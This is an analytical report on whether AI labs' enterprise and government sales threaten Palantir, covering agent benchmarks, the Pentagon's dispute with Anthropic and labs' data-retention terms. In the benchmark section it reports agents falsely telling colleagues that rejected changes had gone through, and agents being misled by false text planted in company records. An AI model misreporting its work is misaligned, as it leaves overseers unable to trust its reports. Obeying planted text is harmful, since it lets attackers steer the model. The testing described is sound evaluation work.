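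BBVA is a founding partner of DeployCo, so it has an interest in praising OpenAI's engineers. But credit risk is a core concern for a bank, and the engineer evidently understood the problem well enough to help. That is hard to reconcile with Karp's description of people reading reports over coffee. The purchase of Northslope a few weeks after the interview makes his description even harder to accept, because the former Palantir employees there presumably still know how to do the job.

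The same result also partly supports Karp. A tool that is right 80% of the time still needs a person to check its work, and nobody would let it approve loans unsupervised. Palantir faces this problem too, but it can limit the model with fixed rules. BBVA's tool relies on more agents to check the work, and they can also make mistakes.

Karp also said of Anthropic, "Most of the things they talk about in public are running on Palantir." If this were true of the companies in the labs' announcements, the customers the labs advertise would also be Palantir's. The Miami Herald article includes no examples from Karp. The labs' launch announcements don't name any company that left Palantir for them, and State Farm's endorsement of Frontier credits OpenAI's platform and "deployment expertise" without mentioning Palantir.

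## Could AI agents do the integration work that Palantir is paid for?

If AI agents can connect a company's systems and build applications on top of them, the company may need only a model and some good engineers. This is the most serious version of the threat, and it depends on three premises.

Much of Palantir's price probably pays for integration. Outsiders can't tell exactly how much, because a subscription also covers software, upkeep and help from engineers, but Palantir's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* suggests that integration is a large part of what customers want. Palantir says organisations frequently try to build their own data platforms before they buy one, usually with a mix of consultants, packaged software and their own IT staff. It gives the example of an American military department that spent more than $1 billion on a planning system and never got it. Palantir says its own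 software "can be ready in days", whereas internal development may take months or years.

That advantage depends on internal development staying slow. The argument's second premise is that internal development will speed up because agents can now write and maintain this kind of software. The third is that a customer could therefore do the integration work for less than Palantir charges, either alone or with engineers from a lab's service arm.

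AI agents could threaten Palantir's business even if no customers leave. A customer that could plausibly build its own system within a few months can ask for a lower price when its contract is up for renewal.

### A late part, handled two ways

Suppose a pump maker learns on March 2 that 500 motors due on March 9 won't arrive until March 23. Each pump needs one motor. The warehouse holds 120 motors, but the company keeps 40 for repairs. It records customer orders in a sales system, stock in a purchasing system and the production plan in a factory system. These figures and those in the table are invented.

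| Customer | Pumps ordered | Due | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | 60 | March 12 | Penalty for late delivery |
| Water company | 80 | March 16 | Accepts partial deliveries |
| Distributor | 100 | April 3 | Flexible |

The company can use 80 motors now. It should build all 60 of the hospital group's pumps and 20 of the water company's, and warn the water company that its other 60 will be late. The distributor can wait for the new motors. This plan is easy to work out once someone has gathered all the facts.

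If the company uses Palantir, engineers have already brought the facts together in the Ontology, Palantir's shared model of the business. They have defined "available motors" as stock minus the repair reserve, and linked each shipment to the pumps and orders that depend on it. An agent can follow those links from the late shipment to the three orders, then propose a new plan through an action such as "Reschedule order". Under the company's rules, this action can't touch the repair reserve, and an account manager must approve any change to a promised date. After the approval, Palantir's software sends the changes to the three systems and records who approved them.

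The company could instead give an agent accounts on all three systems and ask it to solve the problem. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) describes manufacturing agents that do roughly this. They monitor orders, equipment and unfinished work, draw up a new schedule when something goes wrong, and send it to the factory system.

This agent would first have to discover that two different part codes refer to the same motor. A good model could probably work that out from the descriptions and past orders. The repair reserve is harder. The agent may find it if the purchasing system has a field for it, but if the warehouse manager keeps 40 motors back without recording it, the agent has no way to find out. It would then count 120 motors and promise the water company 60 pumps on time, when the factory can build only 20.

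The agent also needs to know who may change a delivery date. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) points out that whether an action complies with company policy can depend on earlier approvals and records. Moving the water company's delivery breaks policy unless the account manager has already agreed, but the change in the sales system looks the same either way.

Then the agent has to make the changes. Suppose the factory system accepts the new plan but the sales system rejects the new date. The factory would follow the new plan while the sales staff kept promising customers the old date. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists partial failures like this among the main difficulties for agents in business software, along with mismatched records and emails that contain malicious instructions. A careful agent would notice the rejection and retry, undo the first change or ask for help.

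The company can supply most of what the agent lacks. It could write a page of definitions, restrict the agent's accounts, and have the agent write a small program that checks the rules and logs every change. This would give it a miniature Ontology for one problem, probably at a tiny fraction of Palantir's price. Palantir's case is stronger if the company has 50 such problems across several factories. The programs would all have to use the same definition of an available motor, and someone would have to maintain them.

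### How often do agents get it wrong?

Palantir's most obvious reply is that mistakes in live operations are expensive. Several teams tested agents on business software in 2026, and their results support this reply, though less strongly for the newest models.

The most encouraging results for a company that wants to do without Palantir come from researchers at ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT departments. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave agents 729 tasks in ServiceNow's own system, in the programming platform GitLab, and in ERPNext, which companies use for accounts, stock and orders. Some agents wrote code that called each system's API, others clicked through its screens, and a third group could use only a ready-made list of tools.

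The agents that wrote code completed 73% to 79% of the tasks, depending on the model. Those that used the screens did about as well but cost more. With Claude Opus 4.6, using the screens cost $3.97 per task, compared with $1.22 for writing code. The agents with ready-made tools completed only 33% to 39%. In one case, an agent found the iPad it was supposed to order but had no tool for placing the order, so it filed a support ticket.

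This looks awkward for Palantir, because the actions in its Ontology are also ready-made tools. But Bechard and colleagues measured only whether the agents completed their tasks, and companies limit an agent's tools partly to prevent harmful changes. The agents with tools were also given free, off-the-shelf ones that nobody had adapted to the work, whereas Palantir's engineers define actions for each customer. And each task involved only one system, so the test left out the hardest part of the pump maker's problem. The models date from early 2026, though, and newer ones would probably do better.

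*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 tasks in customer-records software in October. The agents had to talk to a user over several turns, follow the business's rules and leave the records in the right state. The best system succeeded 84% of the time and the worst 64%.

AI agents are also still weak at planning. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) tested nine agent designs, each with four models, on consulting cases, a simulated project business and the Beer Game, a classic supply-chain exercise in which players control their stock but see the effects of their decisions only after a delay. No combination of design and model was reliable across all the tasks.

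*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest to the pump maker's situation. The researchers used a commercial product called Era to simulate whole companies, with working copies of ten systems such as Salesforce, Jira and Slack. They ran 19 models three times each on 41 tasks designed to lead them into mistakes. Software between the agents and the systems recorded and blocked every attempted change, usually returning a clear message that nothing had changed.

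The agents broke the rules in 918 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, or 40%. The rate should be much lower for ordinary work, since these tasks were designed to trap them. But even the four models with the fewest violations broke the rules in 22% to 24% of their runs. One of those four, Amazon's Nova Pro, did only a quarter of its tasks correctly. GPT-6 Astra had the highest share of correct tasks, at 72%.

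The kinds of mistake matter more for Palantir than the total number. The most common was a false claim, made in 290 runs, typically when the agent told a customer or colleague that a change had gone through after the system had rejected it. In 266 runs, agents accepted false or misleading text that the researchers had planted in the company's records. In one task, 16 of the 19 models reported a solved support ticket as open because of planted Slack messages, although the ticketing system showed that nobody had reopened it. Agents broke a stated company policy in only 13 runs, but few tasks tested this directly.

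So the pump maker's agent might well follow the approval rule, then tell the water company that its new date is confirmed even though the sales system has rejected it. Palantir's approach lets staff check the log instead of relying on the agent's report. But the researchers' software also kept a complete log, so a customer could get this protection without Palantir.

This reply will weaken as models improve. In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules in more than half of its runs, GPT-6 Sol in 41% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 29%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 broke them in 37% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 22%. Newer models aren't always better, as Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5. Still, a company planning a system for 2028 would be unwise to assume 2026 error rates.

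### Who sets the rules, and who knows the business?

Better models weaken the argument about permissions and audit much less. If the pump maker breaks a promise to a hospital, the hospital will want to know who decided that. A more capable model might make a better decision, but it couldn't give itself the authority to make it. Regulators and auditors will also want records that the agent can't alter.

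Some evidence suggests that rules work better outside the model. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) added a separate layer of company policy to an agent and tested it on two sets of business tasks. With the layer, the success rate rose by 15 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model and the tasks. The largest gain went to GPT-4.1, an old model, so good rules may partly make up for a weaker model. One of the sets contained only 26 tasks, though, so the exact figures don't mean much.

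These results show that companies need controls, but not that Palantir has to provide them. Copying Palantir's detailed permissions and audit logs would take a lot of work, but a company with simpler needs could use the permissions built into its existing systems or into OpenAI's Frontier platform.

Palantir can also argue that somebody has to record what a company's staff know. A stronger model couldn't account for the pump maker's repair reserve, for example, if nobody had written it down. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) tested this by having three frontier models answer questions about business data. A short document explaining what the data meant raised their accuracy by 17 to 23 points, from about half to about 68% or 69%. The three models scored within five points of each other both with and without the document, so switching models made less difference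 than adding the document.

That supports Palantir's view that context matters more than the choice of model, but the document was only four kilobytes, about a page and a half of text. If such a short document provides so much of the benefit, customers may wonder why they need a large contract to get the rest. Palantir could fairly reply that answering questions is much easier than changing live orders, and that a third of the answers were still wrong.

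Agents are also starting to collect this knowledge themselves. *AgentOnto* (2026) describes an agent that organises a company's scattered information into an ontology, then sets itself practice tasks to find and fix the gaps. It improved the accuracy of data analysis on two public data sources, and the researchers also tried it in a real company. People still confirm the feedback that the agent uses to update the ontology, but they would be checking definitions instead of spending months writing them, which is a much smaller job to hire Palantir for. This may be the Palantir reply that agents weaken most, at least for knowledge that exists in documents, messages or old records. Agents will struggle more with things that only the warehouse manager knows, and with disputes between departments over whose definition is right.

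### Companies that have built their own

The best-known case so far is Starbucks. Sirtori and Ford (2026), in *Starbucks taps AI to cut reliance on Microsoft, IBM software*, reported on July 9 that the company was developing its own software to replace what it buys from Microsoft to track stock and from IBM to organise maintenance. Their source was an internal presentation, which described AI-assisted coding as key to replacing the IBM product. Some of the new software could be in use by the end of 2027 if it passes its tests.

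Starbucks spends about $400 million a year on software. Its chief technology officer, Anand Varadarajan, told staff that it had clear opportunities to spend less, and the company was reviewing every technology contract. In some cases it wanted to replace products that its engineers already had to adapt heavily. That detail should worry Palantir more than which products they were, because Palantir's software also needs a lot of adapting to each customer.

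The savings are still small. Starbucks's technology team expected to cut software spending by about $10 million in the year to September, or 2.5% of the annual software bill, and none of that can have come from tools the company hadn't yet introduced. Sirtori and Ford also warn that building software can mean higher maintenance and labour costs in the long run. Starbucks had been working for several years on a replacement for Oracle's till software, so building a replacement can be slow even for a big company with a strong motive.

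Starbucks also recently retired an AI system that had miscounted stock and slowed down baristas, and staff went back to counting by hand (Rogelberg, 2026, *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*). The case shows how quickly a mistake in daily operations can cancel out the savings, but it is limited evidence about AI-written software, since a program that an agent helped to write needn't use AI when it runs.

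Semafor suggested that Starbucks might be an early sign of large companies overcoming their inertia. It contrasted the news with a prediction made in May by Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that large companies would change slowly because they are "much more obsessed with getting things right".

Smaller companies have gone further. Greenleaf Management, a property manager in Atlanta with about 55 employees, replaced Salesforce with an application it built with Claude Code and tools from the start-up Replit. Bratton's *How Small Firms Use Claude to Quit Salesforce* reports that the company saves about $100,000 a year. PYMNTS's *Starbucks Brews In-House Tools in Shift From Big Tech* mentions five companies with 20 to 70 staff that had left Salesforce or HubSpot within six months. A company of that size is unlikely to be a Palantir customer, and its customer records are far simpler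 than an airline's operations.

NRC Health, which surveys patients for hospitals, is a more worrying example for Palantir. It depended on an outside vendor's 18-year-old survey platform for 30% to 40% of its revenue. IT Revolution's *Production > Prototype* (2026), a summary of a talk by NRC Health's director of software engineering, reports that two engineers replaced the platform in 90 days and saved $500,000 in payments to the vendor. They gave their AI tools a "lore repository" of information about the business, similar to the pump maker's page of definitions. The slowest part was getting feedback from colleagues.

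Such projects now seem to be common. In a 2026 Retool survey of 817 practitioners, cited by the investment firm Activant Capital, 35% said their teams had replaced at least one bought tool with their own software. Retool sells tools for building internal software, so its respondents were probably already keen on the idea. The most common targets were internal administration and workflow tools, which are generally easier to replace than a system that runs a factory.

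Bennatti, in *AI Replacing SaaS*, quotes Palantir as saying that it, too, replaced its "old expensive CRM" (customer relationship management software) with one built on AIP in a few months. Palantir presumably said this to advertise AIP, but it also shows that a company with good engineers can replace a supplier quickly, and some of Palantir's customers have good engineers.

None of these companies replaced Palantir, and most of the software they replaced did one job. The cases are good evidence that agents make it cheaper to build business applications. There is much less evidence that a company can use agents to connect dozens of systems and keep everything running for years.

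### Palantir's engineers get faster too

AI can also speed up Palantir's side of the work. Shyam Sankar, its chief technology officer, said in February that the company had an AI version of its forward-deployed engineer. Constellation Research reported that it could help move a company from an old version of SAP's business software to a new one in "as little as 2 weeks", a job that had previously taken years. Two weeks is Palantir's best case, and Sankar was speaking to investors. But even a much smaller improvement would let Palantir take on more customers without hiring many more engineers.

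Only this reply gets stronger as models improve. Palantir can buy the same models as its customers, and it already has the software, experience and reusable parts. A customer starting from scratch would have to catch up while Palantir was also getting faster.

If a migration takes two weeks instead of years, customers will expect to pay less for it, and a lab's engineers or an ordinary consultancy may be able to offer something similar. Palantir would then have to earn its money from the software that remains after the engineers leave. Its executives seem to accept this. On the results call for the last quarter of 2025, they said that better models were driving the "commoditization of cognition", according to the transcript in AllMind AI's *Q4 2025 Palantir Technologies Inc Earnings Call*. They put Palantir among the companies that profit from what customers can build with cheap intelligence.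 That will work only if the Ontology remains hard to copy as intelligence gets cheaper.

### Vellante's two scenarios

Four days after Karp's CNBC interview, technology analyst Dave Vellante described two possible outcomes in SiliconANGLE's *Alex Karp, frontier models and the real fight for Enterprise AI* (2026). Both concern what he calls the "system of intelligence", the layer that holds a company's definitions, rules, processes and permissions. Palantir's Ontology is one version of it.

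In the first scenario, the labs come to dominate the whole stack of AI software. Vellante draws on modelling by his colleague David Floyer, who applies Wright's law, the observation that costs fall predictably as total production grows. The labs have the most users and computing power, so their models would become both the best and the cheapest for useful work. Companies would stop worrying about the price of tokens because they would compare it with the cost of employing people. The labs would also have a strong reason to move beyond models, since otherwise they would only supply the platforms that kept the profits. They could build the missing layer gradually. An assistant's memory of one user could grow into a team's shared memory, and records of agents' work could become a description of how the company operates.

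In the second scenario, the most valuable part stays in each company's own layer and the models become interchangeable. A model may reason very well but lack information specific to the company, such as which definition of revenue is official or who must approve a change to a customer's payment terms. Vellante reports the view that the labs are research organisations without the patience for years of messy implementation work. Palantir, Microsoft, SAP, Databricks and others would have an advantage because they already work closely with companies' data and processes. He considers Palantir's ontology far more mature than that of Databricks, a data-platform company moving into the same business.

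Vellante suggests that Palantir and the labs may "need each other until they no longer do". He thinks the market will split among several kinds of supplier, with neither side winning outright.

The labs' spending on engineers since May counts against the idea that they can't or won't do implementation work. The first scenario also has weak points. Vellante admits that some of Floyer's forecasts need updating, and lower costs alone wouldn't give a model information about the pump maker's repair reserve.

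The second scenario isn't necessarily good for Palantir either. Palantir would have to share the market with much larger companies, and it could also lose business to its own customers. Vellante advises technology executives to start building their own system of intelligence and keep it separate from any one model. A company that did this with its own engineers and agents would keep the value in its own layer, as the second scenario predicts, and might still pay a lab for tokens but no longer pay Palantir.

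## Are the labs taking over Palantir's place in government?

A manufacturer that wants to replace Palantir mainly needs good engineers. An army also needs a supplier that is authorised to handle secrets, and getting that authorisation can take years. This has long favoured Palantir, but OpenAI and Anthropic now have military contracts too.

### What a military supplier needs

Anthropic needed a security clearance to support classified projects. It got one at Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The cloud services that host a model also need approval. In June 2025 the government authorised Claude under FedRAMP, its scheme for vetting cloud services, and at two of the Pentagon's own security levels. These were the highest ratings for sensitive but unclassified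 information. Secret information needs stricter approval. The cloud providers and the Pentagon also test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations.

A supplier then needs a contract through which officials can buy. A new competition can take many months, so officials often prefer to order under an existing agreement. In July 2025, Anthropic got a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

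By that summer, Anthropic had the clearance, the approvals and the contract, but the Pentagon still used Claude mainly through Palantir. Anthropic didn't have software that soldiers and analysts already used every day and that was connected to their data.

### Maven and the $10 billion ceiling

Palantir has such software in its Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports so that military staff can find targets and plan strikes. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on CBS in October that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He denied that the AI picks the targets. Sankar was promoting his own company's product, but if his claim is even roughly right, commanders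 will be reluctant to give Maven up.

The Pentagon awarded Palantir a $480 million contract for Maven in 2024 and raised the limit to about $1.3 billion a year later. In the summer of 2025, the US Army merged 75 contracts into one agreement that lets the Army and other parts of the Pentagon buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over ten years.

The $10 billion is a limit on orders, and the Army hasn't promised to reach it. If the Army spent the full amount evenly over ten years, Palantir would receive $1 billion a year, which is less than half its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that would replace what the Army was already paying under the old contracts.

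The agreement makes Palantir's software easier to buy. An officer can order more of it on terms the Army has already negotiated, while a rival without such a deal must first get a contract. That gives Palantir a real advantage over a newcomer, but it wouldn't protect its business if commanders came to prefer another system.

### The dispute over Claude

Mathews (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products* that Anthropic and Palantir became partners in 2024 to offer Claude to the Pentagon. Claude became part of Maven. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through partners' platforms.

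Anthropic's role was small. It supplied the model but couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't change or switch off a model once it was in place. But the platform companies had to agree to Anthropic's conditions on use, which allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

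In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI site for its staff. Officials said Anthropic must drop all its conditions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put language similar to "all lawful uses" into every contract for AI services.

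Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, alleged that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its models in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Palantir had reported the question to the department. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with Palantir, apart from routine technical matters. The district court later found it undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of its models in the Maduro operation.

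Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without conditions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

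Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and added that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Palantir is a military contractor that also sells ordinary companies access to Claude. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have barred those sales, even to an airline or a hospital.

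OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). The deal allows the military to use OpenAI's tools in classified missions. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater".

Karp joined in during the first week of March, at a conference run by the investment firm a16z. He said that if Silicon Valley took away white-collar jobs and let down the military, the result would be the "nationalization of our technology", and he used a slur for anyone who couldn't foresee this. Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Uses Slur to Describe People* (2026) took this as advice to do whatever the Trump administration asks. Gioino saw a more immediate motive in the risk that Palantir would have to rebuild its products around other models mid-contract.

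On March 12 Karp was more measured. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs [large language models]," he told Mathews. He said that the Pentagon had no plans to use them on Americans, and that he would support limits on how domestic agencies use AI. But he wanted the military to have "wide license", because he said China, Russia and Iran would build the same weapons anyway. That argument deserves an answer on its merits, but it also suits Palantir's interests, since its customer was demanding that freedom.

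### Two labels and two rulings

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic sued on March 9, and has since won under one law and lost under the other.

The first law covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended that label on March 26 and struck it down on August 27, calling the government's broad measures "illegal and baseless". She found that the government was punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it. As evidence, she cited a March 4 email in which Michael told Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract, two days after Michael wrote a memo calling Anthropic hostile. Lin also held that Hegseth had no legal power to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic, which removed the threat to Palantir's commercial sales of Claude. But she accepted that the Pentagon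 may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

The second law, from 2018, defines the risk more broadly, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can hear challenges to it. In April that court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. The court contrasted the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company with judges managing military technology during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On September 25 it upheld the label, two to one.

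Anthropic argued that it had no way to switch Claude off remotely. The majority replied that Anthropic still shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported that the judges assumed Anthropic's intentions were noble but thought them irrelevant. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that Congress had meant the law for deceptive and subversive acts, and that Anthropic had been open about its conditions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying the Pentagon and becoming a national security threat.

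On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the second label stands, and neither side has announced a settlement. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. But the appeals court was concerned with the Pentagon's own systems, and Palantir still listed Claude models for its other customers in November.

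### The military changed its model and kept Maven

Replacing Claude seems to have gone better for Palantir than Gioino feared in March. The Pentagon had given itself until the start of September, 180 days, to remove Claude. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He said the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

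In October Sankar said the Pentagon had completed the change with no effect on operations. He said it now used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that application developers choose among them. According to Michael, soldiers who used Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

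Michael helped to impose the ban and Sankar sells the software, so neither was likely to admit that the change had gone badly. Nobody has published a test of Maven's work before and after the change. The switch also wasn't instant, as the Pentagon was still testing replacements for Claude on classified systems in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). But Palantir's work appears to have moved well before the rest, as one would expect if its software makes models easy to swap.

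This is the best evidence so far for Karp's view that the model is the replaceable part. The customer removed one of the strongest models available, which was deeply embedded in an important military system, but kept the system. Palantir kept its contracts, while Anthropic feared that the measures against it, if fully enforced, could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients.

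But politicians forced this change, so it is weak evidence of what soldiers would have chosen if they could have kept Claude. It went smoothly only because other labs had good enough models and were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. Palantir would have been in far more trouble if OpenAI, Google and xAI had refused the same clause.

Anthropic depended on Palantir in a different way. Palantir's platform gave it a route to military users that it couldn't easily have built alone, but also put another company between Anthropic and its most sensitive customer. When a question about one operation became a national argument, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what Anthropic had said to Palantir. A dispute like that would give a lab good reason to want its own contract.

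OpenAI now has one, so it no longer needs Palantir to get into classified work, though its models still reach Maven's users through Palantir's software. If a command wanted an AI tool for a new task, it could ask OpenAI directly, and OpenAI's own engineers could build it. Palantir would keep its existing work but might never be asked to bid for the new project.

The Pentagon's new policy on models helps Palantir more clearly. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on only one model, whoever made it, because the leading model changes every month or so. A department that wants several models needs a way to switch between them, which Palantir already provides. Michael didn't apply the same reasoning to platforms, but someone in the Pentagon could. Relying on one company for the software around the models carries a similar risk, and replacing Maven would take much longer than replacing Claude.

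### What the labs sell to the government directly

OpenAI and Anthropic have sold to the American government in their own names since 2025. The table lists their main agreements.

| Date | Lab | What the agreement covers | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Prototypes for the Pentagon's military and office work | Up to $200 million |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | Bringing AI into the Pentagon's work; the Pentagon cancelled its Anthropic contracts in 2026 | Up to $200 million over two years |
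| August 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for the staff of federal agencies | $1 per agency for the first year |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Claude for all three branches of government; agencies began removing it in February 2026 | $1 per agency for the first year |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Use of its models in classified missions | No value announced |

Google and xAI also won Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. All of these figures are ceilings, as is the Army's $10 billion, which is 50 times as large as each of them. The $1 deals brought in almost no money and look like a way to get officials used to a product before the price goes up.

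The purpose of the agreements matters more than their dollar value. Most government users of a lab's product use it as a general assistant, to draft memos, summarise reports or look things up. The largest example, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July, as Nextgov reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026), and it added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August. Palantir doesn't depend on this kind of work for its revenue, so it loses very little if a lab wins it.

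A mission system such as Maven is connected to live intelligence and helps people act on it. In September, GenAI.mil was still far from doing this. One official told Vincent that it had no API, couldn't run inside an inbox and didn't let the official build agents. With a personal Claude subscription at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

That complaint is reassuring for Palantir now but worrying in the longer term, because the official blamed the restrictions on the government's systems, and the Pentagon could lift them. It has apparently started to, since a GenAI.mil team was already training sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents in July. If those agents gain access to operational data, staff could build small mission tools themselves, as the pump maker could, though the military would insist on strict permissions and logs.

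Labs can also bypass Palantir when they have something no one else can offer. In April, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, it briefed senior officials on Mythos, its new model with unusual hacking ability. According to news reports cited by the district court, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos that month. Amodei also talked with White House officials about working together. Evidently Mythos was useful without Maven, and a strong enough model can win a lab government users even when the government has officially shut it out.

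So far, the labs haven't taken over Palantir's place in the US government. They have won the business of supplying general assistants, which Palantir never had, and OpenAI is allowed to compete for classified missions. But no lab is known to have replaced a Palantir mission system.

### Do allied governments show the same pattern?

The labs broadly aren't taking Palantir's place abroad, where their agreements with governments are often looser than in the United States. Britain signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. Both were mainly about using AI in public services and the wider economy, and neither committed Britain to buy anything. In September 2025, Britain announced a partnership with Palantir for military planning and targeting. NATO had bought its own version of Palantir's Maven system that spring.

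Allies, unlike the Pentagon, worry that Washington might restrict their access to an American model. Palantir's ability to swap models would help them only if Washington couldn't also restrict the replacement.

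## Do the labs take customers' know-how and use it to compete with them?

Karp's charge that the labs "are stealing" their customers' know-how could mean several things. A lab might train its models on what customers send it, so that one company's methods turn up in answers to its competitors. The lab's staff might read the data. The lab might notice which uses of its models are growing and launch its own products for those uses, or it might learn a partner's plans while developing something with them. The labs' contracts cover training and reading in detail but offer customers much less protection against the last two.

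### Do the labs train on business data?

By default, neither lab trains its models on business customers' data. OpenAI has applied this rule to its API since March 1, 2023, and it makes the same promise for ChatGPT Enterprise and its other business products in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Anthropic has the same default for its commercial products, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. OpenAI makes a broader promise in its standard business contract, where it agrees not to use customers' content "to develop or improve the Services" unless they explicitly agree. That should also stop it from searching an airline's prompts for ideas for an airline product.

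Kahn is right that customers have to opt in. A company can do this through Anthropic's Development Partner Program. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* then let Anthropic train models on whatever the company submits.

Anthropic may also train on a conversation if a single employee at the airline clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on one of Claude's answers. It then stores the whole conversation for up to five years, and removes the link to the user and the company before training on it. The stored conversation doesn't include files from connected programs unless the employee pasted them into the chat. Administrators can turn the buttons off, and probably should if the company is worried about its know-how.

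Kahn found no evidence that the labs train on customers' data without permission, and Karp offered none. But customers can't inspect a training run, so they have to rely on the contract and on the lab's interest in keeping their business. OpenAI's contract normally limits damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but the limit doesn't apply to wilful misconduct. A customer who proved deliberate misuse could claim its lost profits, although proving it would be very hard.

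The promise not to train on customers' data is also a better answer to Karp than Kahn's remark that Anthropic won't start making jumbo jets, because Boeing has more reason to fear that a model trained on its methods will help Airbus.

### Who can read what customers send?

OpenAI and Anthropic normally store business customers' prompts and outputs for a while, mainly to look for abuse, and their staff can read some of this material. Kahn's summary is less accurate on this point, since he writes that the leading labs' policies deny them direct access to it.

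The table shows the default periods for customers who buy directly. They come from OpenAI's API documentation, an OpenAI guide for administrators, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Covered Models*.

| Product | How long the lab keeps prompts and answers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days, in logs for detecting abuse | Longer if the law or safety requires it; some features store data until the customer deletes it |
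| ChatGPT Enterprise | Until the user deletes them | The company can set its own limit, of 90 days or more |
| Anthropic's API | Up to 30 days | Up to two years if Anthropic's software flags a breach of its rules |
| Claude for Work | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days | Up to two years if flagged |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models | At least 30 days | Eligible customers can temporarily use Fable with no retention |

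Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which covers Fable and Mythos, says that no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when automated systems flag it as potentially harmful. Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

Both labs also offer "zero data retention" to customers they approve, meaning they don't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its staff won't see these customers' content even when its software detects a risk, apart from images that may show child sexual abuse. But it reserves the right to give written notice and withdraw zero retention for particular customers and models if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Its staff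 could then read content that the software had flagged.

A reviewer checking for a cyberattack might therefore see something commercially valuable, and companies with sensitive data are right to ask about that risk. But OpenAI's contract rules out having a product manager look through customers' prompts for ideas. OpenAI may use the content only to provide its services, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse.

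### What changes when a company buys through a cloud?

Kahn's main reassurance for large companies was that most of them use the models through Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud, which keeps their data out of the labs' research. This is well supported for most Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's Vertex, because under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* the company has no access to what customers send or receive there.

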